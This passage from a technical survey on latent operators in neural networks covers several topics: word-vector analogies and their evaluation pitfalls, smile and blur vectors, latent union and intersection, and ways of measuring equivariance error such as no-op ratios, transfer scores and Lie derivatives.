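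The linear encoder helps to explain why the operators extend to new angles. If $E(gx) = \varphi E(x)$ holds for enough images to span the space of possible inputs, linearity makes it hold for all of them, including digits at angles absent from training. A nonlinear encoder does not guarantee this. The search for the best step can switch suddenly from one angle to another, so the encoder can remain continuous while the model as a whole still assigns each digit a single pose.

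Dinh and Deny trained on horizontal and vertical shifts separately and tested on both together. Accuracy stayed high for most combinations with either operator, and fell quickly without an operator. They gave the model the true shifts in this test. Training on separate shifts requires far fewer cases, since two directions with 14 positions each have 196 combinations.

Dinh and Deny note that nobody has yet shown such operators to work for unfamiliar transformations in large, complex datasets. They know of no theory that predicts how far an operator remains accurate beyond its training range, what form it should take or which layer of a deep network it should act on. A single linear layer is enough for rotations and shifts in the image plane, but they expect turning a solid object in depth to need more. Their search for the right step also slows as the numbers of possible steps and reference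 images grow.

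## Vector arithmetic, set operations and other algebras

Most of the latent operators described so far are matrices that multiply a code, but the best-known claim of latent algebra involves only addition. A word embedding gives each word a vector learned from the words that occur near it in text. In some embeddings, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Similarly, in image models, adding a "smile vector" to the code of a face makes the decoded face smile.

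### What adding a vector implies

In both cases the latent operator is a translation, $z \mapsto z + v$, with the same $v$ for every input. A translation is a matrix in disguise, because one can append a coordinate that always equals 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix} I & v\\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} z\\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} z+v\\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding $v$ and then $w$ gives the same result as adding them in the reverse order, so all translations commute. If two operations whose order matters, such as rotations about different axes, were represented as exact translations, both orders would give the same code. *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) points out a related symmetry in analogies, where $C + B - A$ answers both "A is to B as C is to what?" and "A is to C as B is to what?"

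Translations also fail for any operation that returns to its start. Suppose that applying $g$ to an input $n$ times restores the input, and that $f(gx) = f(x) + v$ for every $x$. Then

$$f(x) = f(g^nx) = f(x) + nv,$$

so $nv = 0$ and therefore $v = 0$. The only translation that can represent a quarter turn ($n = 4$) or a reflection ($n = 2$) is the one that changes nothing, and the code is then invariant.

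Even if some error is allowed, no translation predicts the codes over a full cycle better than leaving them unchanged. As $g$ takes $x$ around its cycle, the $n$ steps from each code to the next add up to zero, so their average is zero. This average is the constant vector with the smallest squared error.

In a database of facts, a symmetric relation such as "is married to" leads back to the starting item when applied twice. TransE represents a relation by a vector that is added to one item's code to reach the other's. *RotatE* (2019) explains that the vector for a symmetric relation must then be zero, which pushes married people's codes together. RotatE represents relations by rotating complex numbers instead, so a half turn can represent a symmetric relation.

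The edit "make this person smile" should leave a face that is already smiling unchanged. If the edit adds a fixed vector $v$ to the latent code $z$, then $z + v = z$ for even one smiling face implies $v = 0$. A nonzero smile vector can therefore be exact only for faces that are not yet smiling.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, show how translations of this restricted kind could arise. In their model, a word is a list of attributes $\alpha^k$, such as feminine or masculine, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. Every attribute independently affects which words occur nearby. Vectors built from the logarithms of the co-occurrence rates then have the form

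$$W = c + \sum_k \alpha^k u_k.$$

Changing attribute $k$ from $-1$ to $+1$ adds $2u_k$, whatever the other attributes are, so the analogies are exact. But swapping masculine and feminine adds $2u_k$ to some words and subtracts it from others, so the swap is not a translation.

### How analogy tests flattered the claim

The standard test uses three words, $a$, $a^*$ and $b$, such as "debug", "debugging" and "scream". The program computes $b + a^* - a$ and returns the word whose vector is closest in direction to the result, which should be "screaming". In practice, most programs exclude the three input words from the possible answers.

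Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed this restriction. The program then returned $b$ in 93 per cent of cases and $a^*$ in another 5 per cent, so it was right at most 2 per cent of the time. For example, adding the difference between "debug" and "debugging" to "scream" usually gives a vector closest to "scream" itself.

Two later papers measured the same effect on other word vectors. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) used the same questions as Linzen, and *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) used a different set. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

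| Source and test | Input words excluded | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nissim and colleagues, standard formula | 74 | 21 |
| Nissim and colleagues, formula that multiplies similarities | 75 | 47 |
| Fournier and colleagues, word endings (word2vec) | 68.6 | 9.9 |
| Fournier and colleagues, word endings (GloVe) | 64.5 | 22.4 |
| Fournier and colleagues, factual relations (word2vec) | 19.8 | 20.3 |

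The slight rise in the last row is possible because an input word is sometimes the correct answer. Nissim and colleagues give the example of questions about countries and their languages, which are in the set that Fournier and colleagues used.

The restriction also distorted a well-known argument about bias. For the analogy "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the usual program returned "gynecologist". The restriction ruled out "doctor", which the program returned once Nissim and colleagues removed the restriction. They accept that word embeddings contain human biases but consider analogies a poor way to find them.

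Even with the input words excluded, a correct answer may not depend on the translation $a^* - a$. Because a plural is close to its singular, Linzen got 70 per cent of plurals right by ignoring $a$ and $a^*$ and returning the nearest neighbour of $b$. Moving in the opposite direction, to $b - (a^* - a)$, still got 45 per cent right.

Linzen also reversed the questions. If adding $v$ leads from a city to its state, subtracting $v$ should lead back, but accuracy for American cities fell from 69 to 17 per cent. Adding $v$ to two different city vectors gives two different results, so no single $v$ can take both cities exactly to the same state.

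Word vectors nevertheless contain some real regularity. Fournier and colleagues compared the vector differences for correctly matched pairs, such as France and Paris, with those for shuffled pairs, such as France and Beijing. Shuffled differences can also be roughly parallel, because countries lie in one region of the space and capitals in another. The table gives the average cosine similarity between differences, which would be 1 if every pair differed by the same vector. The last column gives the probability that a similarity drawn from the true pairs exceeds one drawn from the shuffled pairs, where 0.5 is chance.

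| Relation (word2vec) | True pairs | Shuffled pairs | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections, such as plurals | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derived words | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Facts, such as capitals | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Word meanings, such as antonyms | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflections thus have a fairly consistent direction, though they are far from exact vector translations. For facts, most of the parallelism remains after the pairs are shuffled, so it carries little information about which capital belongs to which country.

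A translation may be clearer in one part of a code than in the whole. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing on the internal vectors of the language model Llama-2-7b. They allowed the input words as answers but considered only words from the same task. Accuracy rose from 47 per cent on the raw vectors to 80 per cent after they multiplied the vectors by a matrix built from parts of the network that copy word meanings. They did not expect this to work for opposites, because going from "possible" to "impossible" and back returns to the starting word, and adding the same nonzero vector twice cannot do that.

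*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) defends vector arithmetic as an account of what makes an analogy good. People rated the answers of most of the six language models in the study higher than human answers, and the models' answers also fitted the arithmetic better. But the researchers measured this fit in GloVe vectors, so the result does not show that the language models themselves use vector arithmetic.

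### Smile vectors

White computes a smile vector by subtracting the average code of unsmiling faces from the average code of smiling ones. If smiling is a translation in latent space, adding this vector to the code of any individual face should make that face smile. Computing the vector is not evidence of this, because such a difference exists for any two sets of images.

The average can also pick up attributes correlated with the intended one in the dataset. When White subtracted an early smile vector, faces lost their smiles but also looked more male. In the dataset, 53 per cent of the women but only 40 per cent of the men were smiling. Repeating some images to balance the groups removed the effect.

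White tested the vectors mainly by looking at decoded faces, but also measured how accurately the smile vector's dot product with a code identified smiling faces. The accuracy was 87 per cent in a variational autoencoder and 68 per cent in another kind of image model. This shows that a smile can be detected from the code, but not that adding the vector produces one.

### A case in which actions do look like translations

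An object that moves in a plane without wrapping around is a better candidate for translations, since its movements commute and never form a cycle. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, trained a network on images of a coloured dot on a white canvas. Each action $a$ moved the dot by up to 16 pixels in each direction. The network has an encoder $f$ and a forward model $g$, which predicts the next code from the current code and the action. In place of a decoder, an inverse model $h$ infers the action from two successive codes. The loss is

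$$\lVert g(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert h(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t\rVert^2.$$

The second term prevents the trivial solution in which every image has the same code. When Ivashkov and colleagues removed the term, the codes collapsed to a single point.

The loss does not require translations, but the trained model behaved as $g(z, a) \approx z + \rho(a)$, where the vector $\rho(a)$ hardly depends on $z$. Ivashkov and colleagues suggest that the inverse model favours this solution because the simplest way to make an action recoverable is to store it in the difference between the two codes.

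They started from the code of one image and applied the forward model five times, without using the later images. The predicted codes stayed close to the codes of the true images throughout. This shows that the forward model is accurate over several steps, but a model whose displacements varied across the latent space could also pass this test.

The layout of the codes is more direct evidence. Almost all their variation lay in two of 64 dimensions, and a square grid of dot positions produced a nearly square grid of codes, with some distortion near the edges. On an even grid, the same movement shifts the code by the same vector everywhere. The paper gives no numerical error for the translation, but one could calculate it by measuring how much $g(z,a) - z$ varies with $z$.

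Ivashkov and colleagues note that translations need not appear when variables are periodic or when the order of actions matters. In another experiment, they trained on images of a robot arm with two rotating joints. The codes varied mainly in four dimensions and formed cylinders in three-dimensional projections, as expected if each joint angle traced a circle. This fits the argument above, because a full turn of a joint must lead back to the same code.

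### Operations that cannot be undone

Moving the dot back undoes its movement, but many operations have no inverse. A semigroup meets the same conditions as a group, except that it need not contain inverses or an operation that changes nothing.

Blurring is a good example. Let $B_t$ blur an image by letting brightness spread like heat for a time $t \ge 0$. If we write the image as a sum of waves, $B_t$ multiplies each wave of frequency $\omega$ by $e^{-\omega^2t}$. Two blurs in a row therefore give

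$$e^{-\omega^2s}\,e^{-\omega^2t} = e^{-\omega^2(s+t)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad B_sB_t = B_{s+t}.$$

Applying one blur after another adds their times, and because times are never negative, no blur undoes another. Undoing $B_t$ would mean multiplying each wave of frequency $\omega$ by $e^{\omega^2t}$, which is huge for fine detail, and a stored image may no longer contain that detail. If $\omega^2t = 7$, the blur shrinks a wave to less than a thousandth of its height, and rounding to 256 grey levels can then erase it.

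Exact latent operators for blurring must still compose correctly, because the proof for groups did not use inverses. Ivashkov and colleagues prove the result directly for semigroups, which need not have inverses. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries $e^{-\lambda_it}$ composes correctly and shrinks coordinates, just as blurring shrinks the amplitudes of waves.

A translation by $tv$ also follows the rule for adding times, because $sv + tv = (s+t)v$, but following this rule does not show that an operator matches blurring. A uniformly grey image stays the same however long one blurs it, so an exact translation would need $v = 0$. White nevertheless computed a useful blur vector by blurring training images and subtracting the average code of the originals from that of the blurred copies. Moving codes in the opposite direction made the decoded pictures sharper. An earlier vector, based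 on human labels, had also made them brighter, apparently because people more often labelled dark images as blurry.

### Carrying union and intersection into latent space

Union and intersection each combine two sets into one. They have no inverses either: if $A \cup B$ is known, many different sets could have been $A$. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2024), in *Transport of Algebraic Structure to Latent Embeddings*, developed a method for performing such operations directly on latent codes. They applied it to regions of a square:

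1. Train an encoder that gives each region a code of 1,024 numbers, and a decoder that tells from the code whether a given point is in the region. Then freeze both.
2. Take a second space with 1,024 coordinates, the "mirrored" space, and choose simple operations on it. The best choice was to take the larger of two numbers in every coordinate for one set operation and the smaller for the other.
3. Connect the latent space to the mirrored space with a bijection $\varphi$, a map that pairs up their points one to one. An invertible neural network computes $\varphi$ and its inverse.
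4. Train only $\varphi$. The training examples are random expressions, such as $A \cap (B \cup C)$, with up to ten regions. The loss compares the decoded result with the true region.

If "larger" stands for union, the latent operations are

$$z_1 \cup z_2 = \varphi^{-1}\big(\max(\varphi(z_1), \varphi(z_2))\big), \qquad z_1 \cap z_2 = \varphi^{-1}\big(\min(\varphi(z_1), \varphi(z_2))\big).$$

These operations obey the laws of sets exactly. One such law is absorption, $A \cup (A \cap B) = A$. Writing $a = \varphi(z_1)$ and $b = \varphi(z_2)$, we get

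$$z_1 \cup (z_1 \cap z_2) = \varphi^{-1}\big(\max(a, \min(a, b))\big) = \varphi^{-1}(a) = z_1,$$

because each $\varphi$ cancels the $\varphi^{-1}$ before it, and the larger of $a$ and $\min(a,b)$ is always $a$. The same cancellation proves that both operations are commutative and associative and that each distributes over the other.

The proof works for any bijection, including an untrained one. The laws therefore hold even if the decoded "union" looks nothing like the true union, and only training can make the two agree.

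For some operations, no amount of training can produce an encoder that turns them into addition without losing information. Pfrommer and colleagues give the example of numbers with the operation $s \bullet t = |s|\,t$. Addition satisfies every law that this operation does. But if a map $\psi$ turned $\bullet$ into addition, then $\psi(0) = \psi(0 \bullet t) = \psi(0) + \psi(t)$, so $\psi(t)$ would be zero for every $t$ and all information would be lost.

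An exact solution exists for regions made of whole grid cells. Each cell can have its own coordinate, equal to 1 if the region includes the cell and 0 if not. By a standard theorem about ordered sets, any exact solution needs at least as many coordinates as cells, so 1,024 numbers are enough for a 32-by-32 grid but not for a finer one.

### Why complementation had to go

The complement of a region consists of all points outside it. Taking the complement twice restores the region, and no region is its own complement. A continuous operation on the whole latent space cannot both return every point to itself when applied twice and leave no point fixed.

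The proof is short when each code is a single number. Let the complement $c$ be a continuous function with $c(c(z)) = z$. The difference $c(z) - z$ changes sign when $z$ is replaced by $c(z)$, because $c(c(z)) - c(z) = z - c(z)$. The difference is therefore zero at some point between $z$ and $c(z)$, and the code at that point is its own complement. Pfrommer and colleagues use a theorem from topology to extend this to any number of coordinates.

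A code that is its own complement would break the laws of sets. A set and its complement have an empty intersection, and their union is the whole space, so the code would have to represent both the empty set and the whole space. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore dropped complementation and kept the eight laws that involve only union and intersection.

The result still allows complements on a restricted set of codes. If every coordinate in the mirrored space is either $1$ or $-1$, flipping all the signs gives a complement that satisfies the laws. This restriction excludes the zero vector, which flipping leaves unchanged, but it also prevents a code from changing gradually from one region to another.

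### Whether obeying the laws improves performance

To test whether the laws matter, Pfrommer and colleagues tried eight operations on the mirrored space, including addition, subtraction and multiplication of coordinates. The 28 possible pairs of operations obey between zero and eight of the laws. For each pair, they trained a new $\varphi$ on the same data, drawn from 10,000 random regions. They scored each prediction by dividing the area it shared with the true region by the total area the two covered.

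Scores tended to rise with the number of laws a pair obeyed. The pair of maximum and minimum, the only one to obey all eight, scored highest. Pairs that obeyed five or six did about as well on short expressions but worse on longer ones. Pairs that obeyed both commutative and both associative laws tended to perform well, while absorption seemed to add little once the other laws held.

Pfrommer and colleagues also trained ordinary networks to compute the union and intersection of two codes directly, one with no guaranteed laws and one that was commutative by construction. Both scored well below the maximum and minimum operations but above the pairs of operations that obeyed similarly few laws, apparently because a flexible network can make up for some missing structure.

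A further test compared predictions for expressions rewritten in equivalent forms, such as $B \cap A$ for $A \cap B$. Maximum and minimum always gave the same answer for equivalent forms, as the proof guarantees. The direct networks became less consistent with each rewriting, and in the worst cases their consistency dropped sharply after two rewritings.

The experiment supports the view that laws help, but the operations also differ in numerical stability. Maximum and minimum never produce a number outside the range of their inputs. One of the alternatives, $2a + 2b$, can multiply a coordinate by 512 over nine steps, which could explain some of its errors on long expressions. A weighted average such as $0.3a + 0.7b$ stays within the range of its inputs but is neither commutative nor associative. Including it would have helped separate the effect of the laws from that of stability.

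## Measuring the error of a latent operation

A latent operator learned from data only approximates its operation. A reported error of 0.01 means little without knowing which quantities it compares, how large the codes are, and how large the error would be without the operator.

### In latent space and after decoding

The equivariance error of a latent operator $\rho(g)$ on an input $x$ is the distance between the codes at the end of the two routes around the square:

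$$\lVert \rho(g)E(x) - E(gx)\rVert.$$

With an autoencoder, one can also decode the result and compare it with the transformed input:

$$\lVert D(\rho(g)E(x)) - gx\rVert.$$

The latent error and the error in the decoded data can differ greatly, because a decoder may ignore some latent directions and magnify others. *Self-Supervised Learning of Universal Latent Spaces for Operator Learning* (Mousavi, Lingsch and colleagues, 2026) examines both effects in an autoencoder for physical fields, such as the velocity of a fluid. Around a typical code of 128 numbers, small changes in only about 68 directions largely survived decoding and re-encoding. An error in the other directions adds to the latent error but barely changes the decoded field. The paper also compares the distance between two codes with the relative distance between their decoded fields, and finds that they typically agree to within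 20 per cent. Without such a check, a small latent error is weak evidence of a small error in the data.

The decoded error also includes the autoencoder's reconstruction error, $\lVert D(E(gx)) - gx\rVert$, which remains even when the latent operator is exact. One should therefore report this error alongside the operator's.

Mousavi and colleagues use a third measure, which involves no latent operator:

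$$\lVert D(E(gx)) - g\,D(E(x))\rVert.$$

The measure was negligible for translations, changes of size and changes of amplitude. The model cuts each field into pieces and stores each piece's position, size and range of values separately from its shape, so these operations change only those stored numbers, in a known way. The trained models had no such mechanism for rotations, but the measure still stayed below the reconstruction error. The rotation result is only weak evidence about the codes. If $g$ preserves distances, the measure cannot exceed the sum of the reconstruction errors for $x$ and $gx$, so it is small for any accurate autoencoder.

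### Identity, inverses and composition

Three further errors check whether the latent operators follow the rules of the group:

- The identity error is $\lVert \rho(e)E(x) - E(x)\rVert$.
- The inverse error is $\lVert \rho(g^{-1})\rho(g)E(x) - E(x)\rVert$.
- The composition defect is $\lVert \rho(g)\rho(h)E(x) - \rho(gh)E(x)\rVert$.

None of the three uses the code of a transformed input, so all three are zero if every operator is the identity matrix. They can also be zero when the operators' errors are consistent with one another. Suppose the codes have length 1 and the learned quarter turn is $R(95)$, so that applying it twice gives $R(190)$. If the learned half turn is $R(180)$, the composition defect is the distance between two unit vectors 10 degrees apart, about 0.174. If the learned half turn is $R(190)$, the defect is zero, although both operators are wrong.

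One should therefore also measure the chain error, $\lVert \rho(g)\rho(h)E(x) - E(ghx)\rVert$, which is the distance between the code reached by several latent steps and the code of the input after the real combined operation. Sun grades each operator on its equivariance error, chain error, composition defect and effect on the outputs that a later part of the network computes from the code.

### Why a raw error misleads

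If the encoder divides every code by 100 and the decoder first multiplies by 100, the reconstructions and the latent matrices stay the same. But latent distances become 100 times smaller, so squared distances become 10,000 times smaller. A squared error of 0.0076 becomes 0.00000076, even though the operator has not improved.

A loss that contains the raw latent error can reward a network for shrinking its codes. In *Learning image representations tied to ego-motion*, Jayaraman and Grauman (2015) trained a network on video from a moving camera so that each kind of camera movement would act on the codes as a matrix. They point out that the error is zero if all codes and matrices are zero. Their loss also required the matrix for one movement to miss by at least a fixed distance on image pairs related by a different movement. That distance sets a scale, so the network could no longer lower its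 loss simply by shrinking the codes.

Dividing the error by the length of the codes removes the effect of scale, and the $D_{\text{LSBD}}$ score described earlier rescales its blocks for this reason. But the resulting error can be misleadingly small if part of the code never changes. For the code $(100, \cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, an operation that leaves the code unchanged when it should apply a quarter turn has an error of only 1.4 per cent of the code's length, even though the part that records the angle is completely wrong.

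The no-op baseline avoids both problems. It is the error from leaving the code unchanged, and dividing by it gives

$$\frac{\lVert \rho(g)E(x) - E(gx)\rVert}{\lVert E(x) - E(gx)\rVert}.$$

A ratio of 0 is perfect, and a ratio of 1 means the operator does no better than leaving the code alone. Rescaling the codes or adding a constant coordinate does not change the ratio, provided the operator handles that coordinate correctly. Jayaraman and Grauman divided their errors by the no-op distance and tested both single movements and combinations of them. For many inputs, averaging the numerator and denominator separately before dividing is safer, because an almost symmetric image can make an individual denominator nearly zero.

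For example, take codes of length 1 and a latent quarter turn that is 5 degrees off, $R(95)$. Two unit vectors separated by an angle $a$ are $2\sin(a/2)$ apart, which gives these values:

| Uses of $R(95)$ | Angle off | Error | No-op error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5° | 0.087 | 1.414 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 10° | 0.174 | 2.000 | 0.087 |
| 3 | 15° | 0.261 | 1.414 | 0.185 |
| 4 | 20° | 0.347 | 0 | – |

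The ratio is undefined after four uses of the operator because four real quarter turns restore the image, which makes the no-op error zero. For a full cycle, one can instead compare the error with the no-op error of a single step. The ratio also depends on the size of the operation. An operator that is 5 degrees off a 10-degree turn has the same error of 0.087, but its ratio is 0.5.

### Two references for a decoded result

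Mousavi and colleagues used both the no-op baseline and the reconstruction error in a test on simulated flows. They encoded two snapshots of a flow, moved halfway along the arc between the codes, and decoded the result. They compared this decoded state with the true state halfway through the interval. Their no-op baseline was the average error of using one of the two snapshots instead. The table gives relative errors in per cent and intervals in time steps of the dataset.

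| Flow | Interval | Latent midpoint | Keeping a snapshot | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressible, random start | 2 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 0.18 |
| Incompressible, random start | 20 | 39.8 | 55.9 | 0.71 |
| Vortex sheet | 2 | 4.6 | 16.4 | 0.28 |
| Vortex sheet | 20 | 68.4 | 87.5 | 0.78 |
| Compressible, with shocks | 2 | 9.7 | 15.7 | 0.62 |
| Compressible, with shocks | 20 | 41.0 | 45.2 | 0.91 |

The reconstruction error for the first flow was 0.32 per cent, so the latent midpoint could improve on keeping a snapshot by at most about 7.6 percentage points. It improved by 6.5 points. The midpoint beat the baseline at every interval on all eleven datasets.

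The two references do not include a simple alternative, the point-by-point average of the two snapshots. Over a short interval, a flow changes almost steadily, so this average is close to the true midpoint. Mousavi and colleagues found that combining two nearby codes gives nearly the normalised average of their fields. The good results over short intervals may therefore have little to do with the latent space.

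### The transfer score

Sun's transfer score combines the no-op baseline with the idea that errors matter only if they affect what the network does next. Let $z$ be the code of an input and $z'$ the code of the transformed input. Let $F$ be a fixed function that reads the code, such as the remaining layers of the network. Then

$$T_F = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(\rho(g)z) - F(z')\rVert}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(z) - F(z')\rVert},$$

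where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. A score of 1 means that the latent operator has the same effect on the output as the real operation. A score of 0 means that it does no better than leaving the code alone, and a negative score means that it does worse. If $F$ returns the code itself, a single use of $R(95)$ scores 0.94. Sun also defines a version based on root-mean-square distances, which gives more weight to large errors. In one layer of the image classifier ResNet-50, the two versions gave 0.602 and 0.603.

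Scores for different operations are hard to compare because their denominators, the no-op errors, differ. In another layer, a hue rotation scored 0.588 and a blur 0.471, although the two operators were about equally accurate. The no-op error for the blur was 0.81 times that for hue. As fractions of the hue no-op error, the remaining errors were therefore 0.41 for hue and $0.81 \times 0.529 = 0.43$ for the blur.

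A score of 0 is ambiguous too. Sun found scores of exactly 0 in the last block of two vision transformers, where no operator could have scored differently because changes to the tested part of the code could not reach the output. Sun excludes cases in which the real operation does not change the output, since the denominator is then zero.

### How errors build up along a chain

Sun's bound on the error of a chain has the same form as the one given earlier for approximate operators, but $L$ now describes the exact operation instead of the latent operator. Suppose that each latent step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and that the exact operation stretches distances by at most a factor $L$, with all distances measured through $F$. The error $E_n$ after $n$ steps then satisfies

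$$E_n \le \varepsilon + L\,E_{n-1}.$$

There are three cases:

- If $L < 1$, old errors shrink, and the total never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L)$.
- If $L = 1$, errors add up to at most $n\varepsilon$.
- If $L > 1$, the bound $\varepsilon(L^n-1)/(L-1)$ grows exponentially.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound after ten steps is about 0.02 for $L = 0.5$, 0.1 for $L = 1$ and 1.13 for $L = 1.5$. Rotations have $L = 1$, and applying $R(95)$ four times gives an error of 0.347, close to the bound of 0.349.

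Sun tested chains of operators in a small convolutional network. The total operation was fixed at either a 90-degree hue rotation or a set amount of blur, while the number of steps varied. Each operator was either a matrix or a matrix with a small convolutional correction. The table gives average transfer scores over three runs.

| Total operation and steps | Matrix | With correction |
|---|---|---|
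| Hue, one operator fitted to 90° | 0.285 | 0.511 |
| Hue, 45° twice | 0.237 | 0.472 |
| Hue, 30° then 60° | 0.249 | 0.488 |
| Hue, 60° then 30° | 0.245 | 0.484 |
| Hue, 22.5° four times | 0.253 | 0.451 |
| Hue, 22.5° once | 0.131 | 0.207 |
| Blur, one operator fitted to the total | 0.610 | 0.760 |
| Blur, two steps | 0.514 | 0.679 |
| Blur, four steps | 0.437 | 0.625 |
| Blur, eight steps | 0.372 | 0.481 |
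| Blur, only one of the eight steps | 0.572 | 0.597 |

For hue, every complete chain came within about 6 points of the operator fitted directly to 90 degrees, and the order of the steps hardly mattered. For blurring, the table shows that eight small blurs scored 24 to 28 points below the direct fit, and lower than one small blur alone. This contradicts Sun's statement that chains come within a few points of a direct fit for both operations. Sun attributes the single blur's high score to saturation, meaning that the first small blur already causes much of the total change in the output. Even so, the later blurs should have brought the code closer to its target, but they moved it further away.

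The cause is uncertain, and magnification of earlier errors remains a possible explanation. Sun rules this out because blurring makes images more alike, and concludes that the operators must become less accurate as the chain moves into unfamiliar codes. But $L$ concerns distances measured through $F$, and Sun's own measurements in ResNet-50 show that blurring typically stretched these slightly. The bound also requires the largest value, and a typical value is little guide to it.

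Sun also found that the matrices agreed with one another best across different paths but matched the real codes worst. As with $R(95)$ and $R(190)$, operators can be consistent with one another and still be wrong.

### Assuming the latent operator

All the errors so far require a latent operator. If theory or the network's design suggests one, a researcher can test it without fitting anything. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, do this for continuous groups by looking at very small operations. Let $g_t$ be an operation of size $t$, such as a rotation by $t$ radians. The Lie derivative of an encoder $f$ is

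$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0}\; \rho(g_t)^{-1} f(g_t x).$$

The Lie derivative $\mathcal{L}f(x)$ measures how fast the code starts to change when one transforms the input and undoes the operation in latent space. For an equivariant encoder, the two changes cancel and the derivative is zero. The local equivariance error is the average of $\lVert \mathcal{L}f(x)\rVert^2$, divided by the number of coordinates in the code. If the derivative is zero for every input and every basic direction of the group, the encoder is equivariant to all operations built up from small ones. The measure cannot test a mirror reflection, because no series of small rotations produces one.

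A major advantage is that the error of a network splits into contributions from its layers. For a layer $h$ followed by a layer $f$,

$$\mathcal{L}(f\circ h)(x) = (\mathcal{L}f)(h(x)) + df\,(\mathcal{L}h)(x),$$

where $df$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at $h(x)$. Each layer contributes its own error, and the later layers magnify or shrink it. Gruver and colleagues found that much of the error in convolutional networks came from layers that reduce the resolution and from nonlinear functions applied to each pixel. They attribute this to aliasing, in which detail too fine for the pixel grid appears as a coarser pattern.

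Aliasing breaks equivariance. For example, with 8 samples across an image, a wave of 7 cycles can give the same samples as a wave of 1 cycle. If the original wave moves slightly to the right, the sampled pattern moves seven times as far to the left. If the wave moves one sample to the right, the pattern moves seven samples to the left, which is the same as one to the right because the pattern repeats every 8 samples. Tests with whole-pixel shifts therefore miss the problem, but the Lie derivative detects it.

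Gruver and colleagues evaluated 410 image classifiers and found that more accurate models had smaller errors under translation. Convolutional networks did no better than other designs of equal accuracy. Gruver and colleagues assumed that the latent operator for class scores was the identity, so these results concern invariance. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) extends the measure to networks that should work at any sampling frequency.

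Assuming the wrong operator can make an equivariant code appear not to be equivariant. For example, the second harmonic of an angle, $(\cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta)$, is exactly equivariant. Its Lie derivative is zero with the correct operator $R(2t)$, but has length 1 at every angle with $R(t)$.

### Fitting the latent operator

Lenc and Vedaldi estimate the operator from pairs of codes before and after the operation. They choose a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ that minimise

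$$\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(A) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(E(gx_i),\, A\,E(x_i) + b\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error and $\mathcal{R}$ penalises complicated matrices. They then test the result on new images.

A large error can come from the method used to fit the matrix, including the choice of penalty, rather than from the code. Lenc and Vedaldi had 1,000 training images to fit a matrix with about a million entries for a small array of gradient histograms. Ordinary least squares overfitted badly. Penalizing the size of the entries helped, but allowing only five nonzero entries in each row worked much better. For a half turn, an exact answer exists because the operation only permutes the numbers in the histograms. The sparse method found it, with no error on new images, and the other two did not.

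Lenc and Vedaldi also tested this approach on AlexNet, an early convolutional image classifier. They transformed an image, used a fitted operator at one layer to compensate for the transformation, and let the remaining layers classify the result. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified. AlexNet misclassified 43 per cent of untransformed images.

| Compensation | Left-right flip | Upside-down flip | Smaller scale | Quarter turn |
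|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 75 | 61 | 75 |
| Layer 1 | 43 | 43 | 45 | 44 |
| Layer 3 | 45 | 46 | 49 | 47 |
| Layer 5 | 44 | 51 | 50 | 53 |

For upside-down flips and quarter turns, the operators restored most of the lost accuracy, especially in early layers. For left-right flips, they did no better than leaving the code unchanged, because the network was already almost invariant. In Lenc and Vedaldi's figures, the operators clearly helped with changes of scale, reducing the error from 61 per cent to between 45 and 50, although Lenc and Vedaldi describe this case as being like left-right flips.

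For these operators, $A$ and $b$ were trained to minimise classification mistakes instead of the distance between codes. From the third layer on, fitting the codes directly gave a smaller latent error but more classification mistakes. A low latent error therefore doesn't always mean that an operator preserves the information the network uses.

### Comparing codes without an operator

Schlesinger and colleagues measure how well the codes of original and transformed inputs determine each other, without assuming or fitting a latent operator. For codes with finitely many values, they use mutual information.

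The entropy $H(X)$ is the average number of bits needed to specify the value of $X$. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $Y$ reduces this. Schlesinger and colleagues take $X = f(x)$ and $Y = f(gx)$ for a random input $x$ and compute the normalised mutual information

$$\text{NMI}(X, Y) = \frac{2\,I(X;Y)}{H(X) + H(Y)}.$$

If the transformed code has four equally likely values, its entropy is 2 bits. The score is 1 if the original code determines the transformed code, 0.5 if it reveals one of the two bits, and 0 if it reveals nothing.

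This measure produced the filter results described earlier. For a quarter turn, the Laplacian's outputs shared all 7.3 bits of their entropy, while the Sobel filter's shared only 1.3 of 6.5 bits. The Sobel filter scored 1 for a half turn, but a test that assumed the output only rotates would have given a large error, because the output also changes sign.

Every equivariant encoder has a perfect score of 1, because $\rho(g)$ gives the new code from the old one and $\rho(g^{-1})$ gives the old code from the new one. But a score of 1 doesn't identify the operator or show that it is a matrix. Any encoder that gives every input its own code scores 1, because the code determines the input and therefore also the transformed input. An autoencoder with perfect reconstruction therefore scores 1, even if a nonlinear relabelling of its codes means that matrices no longer describe the latent operations.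 Invariant codes also score 1 if they carry any information.

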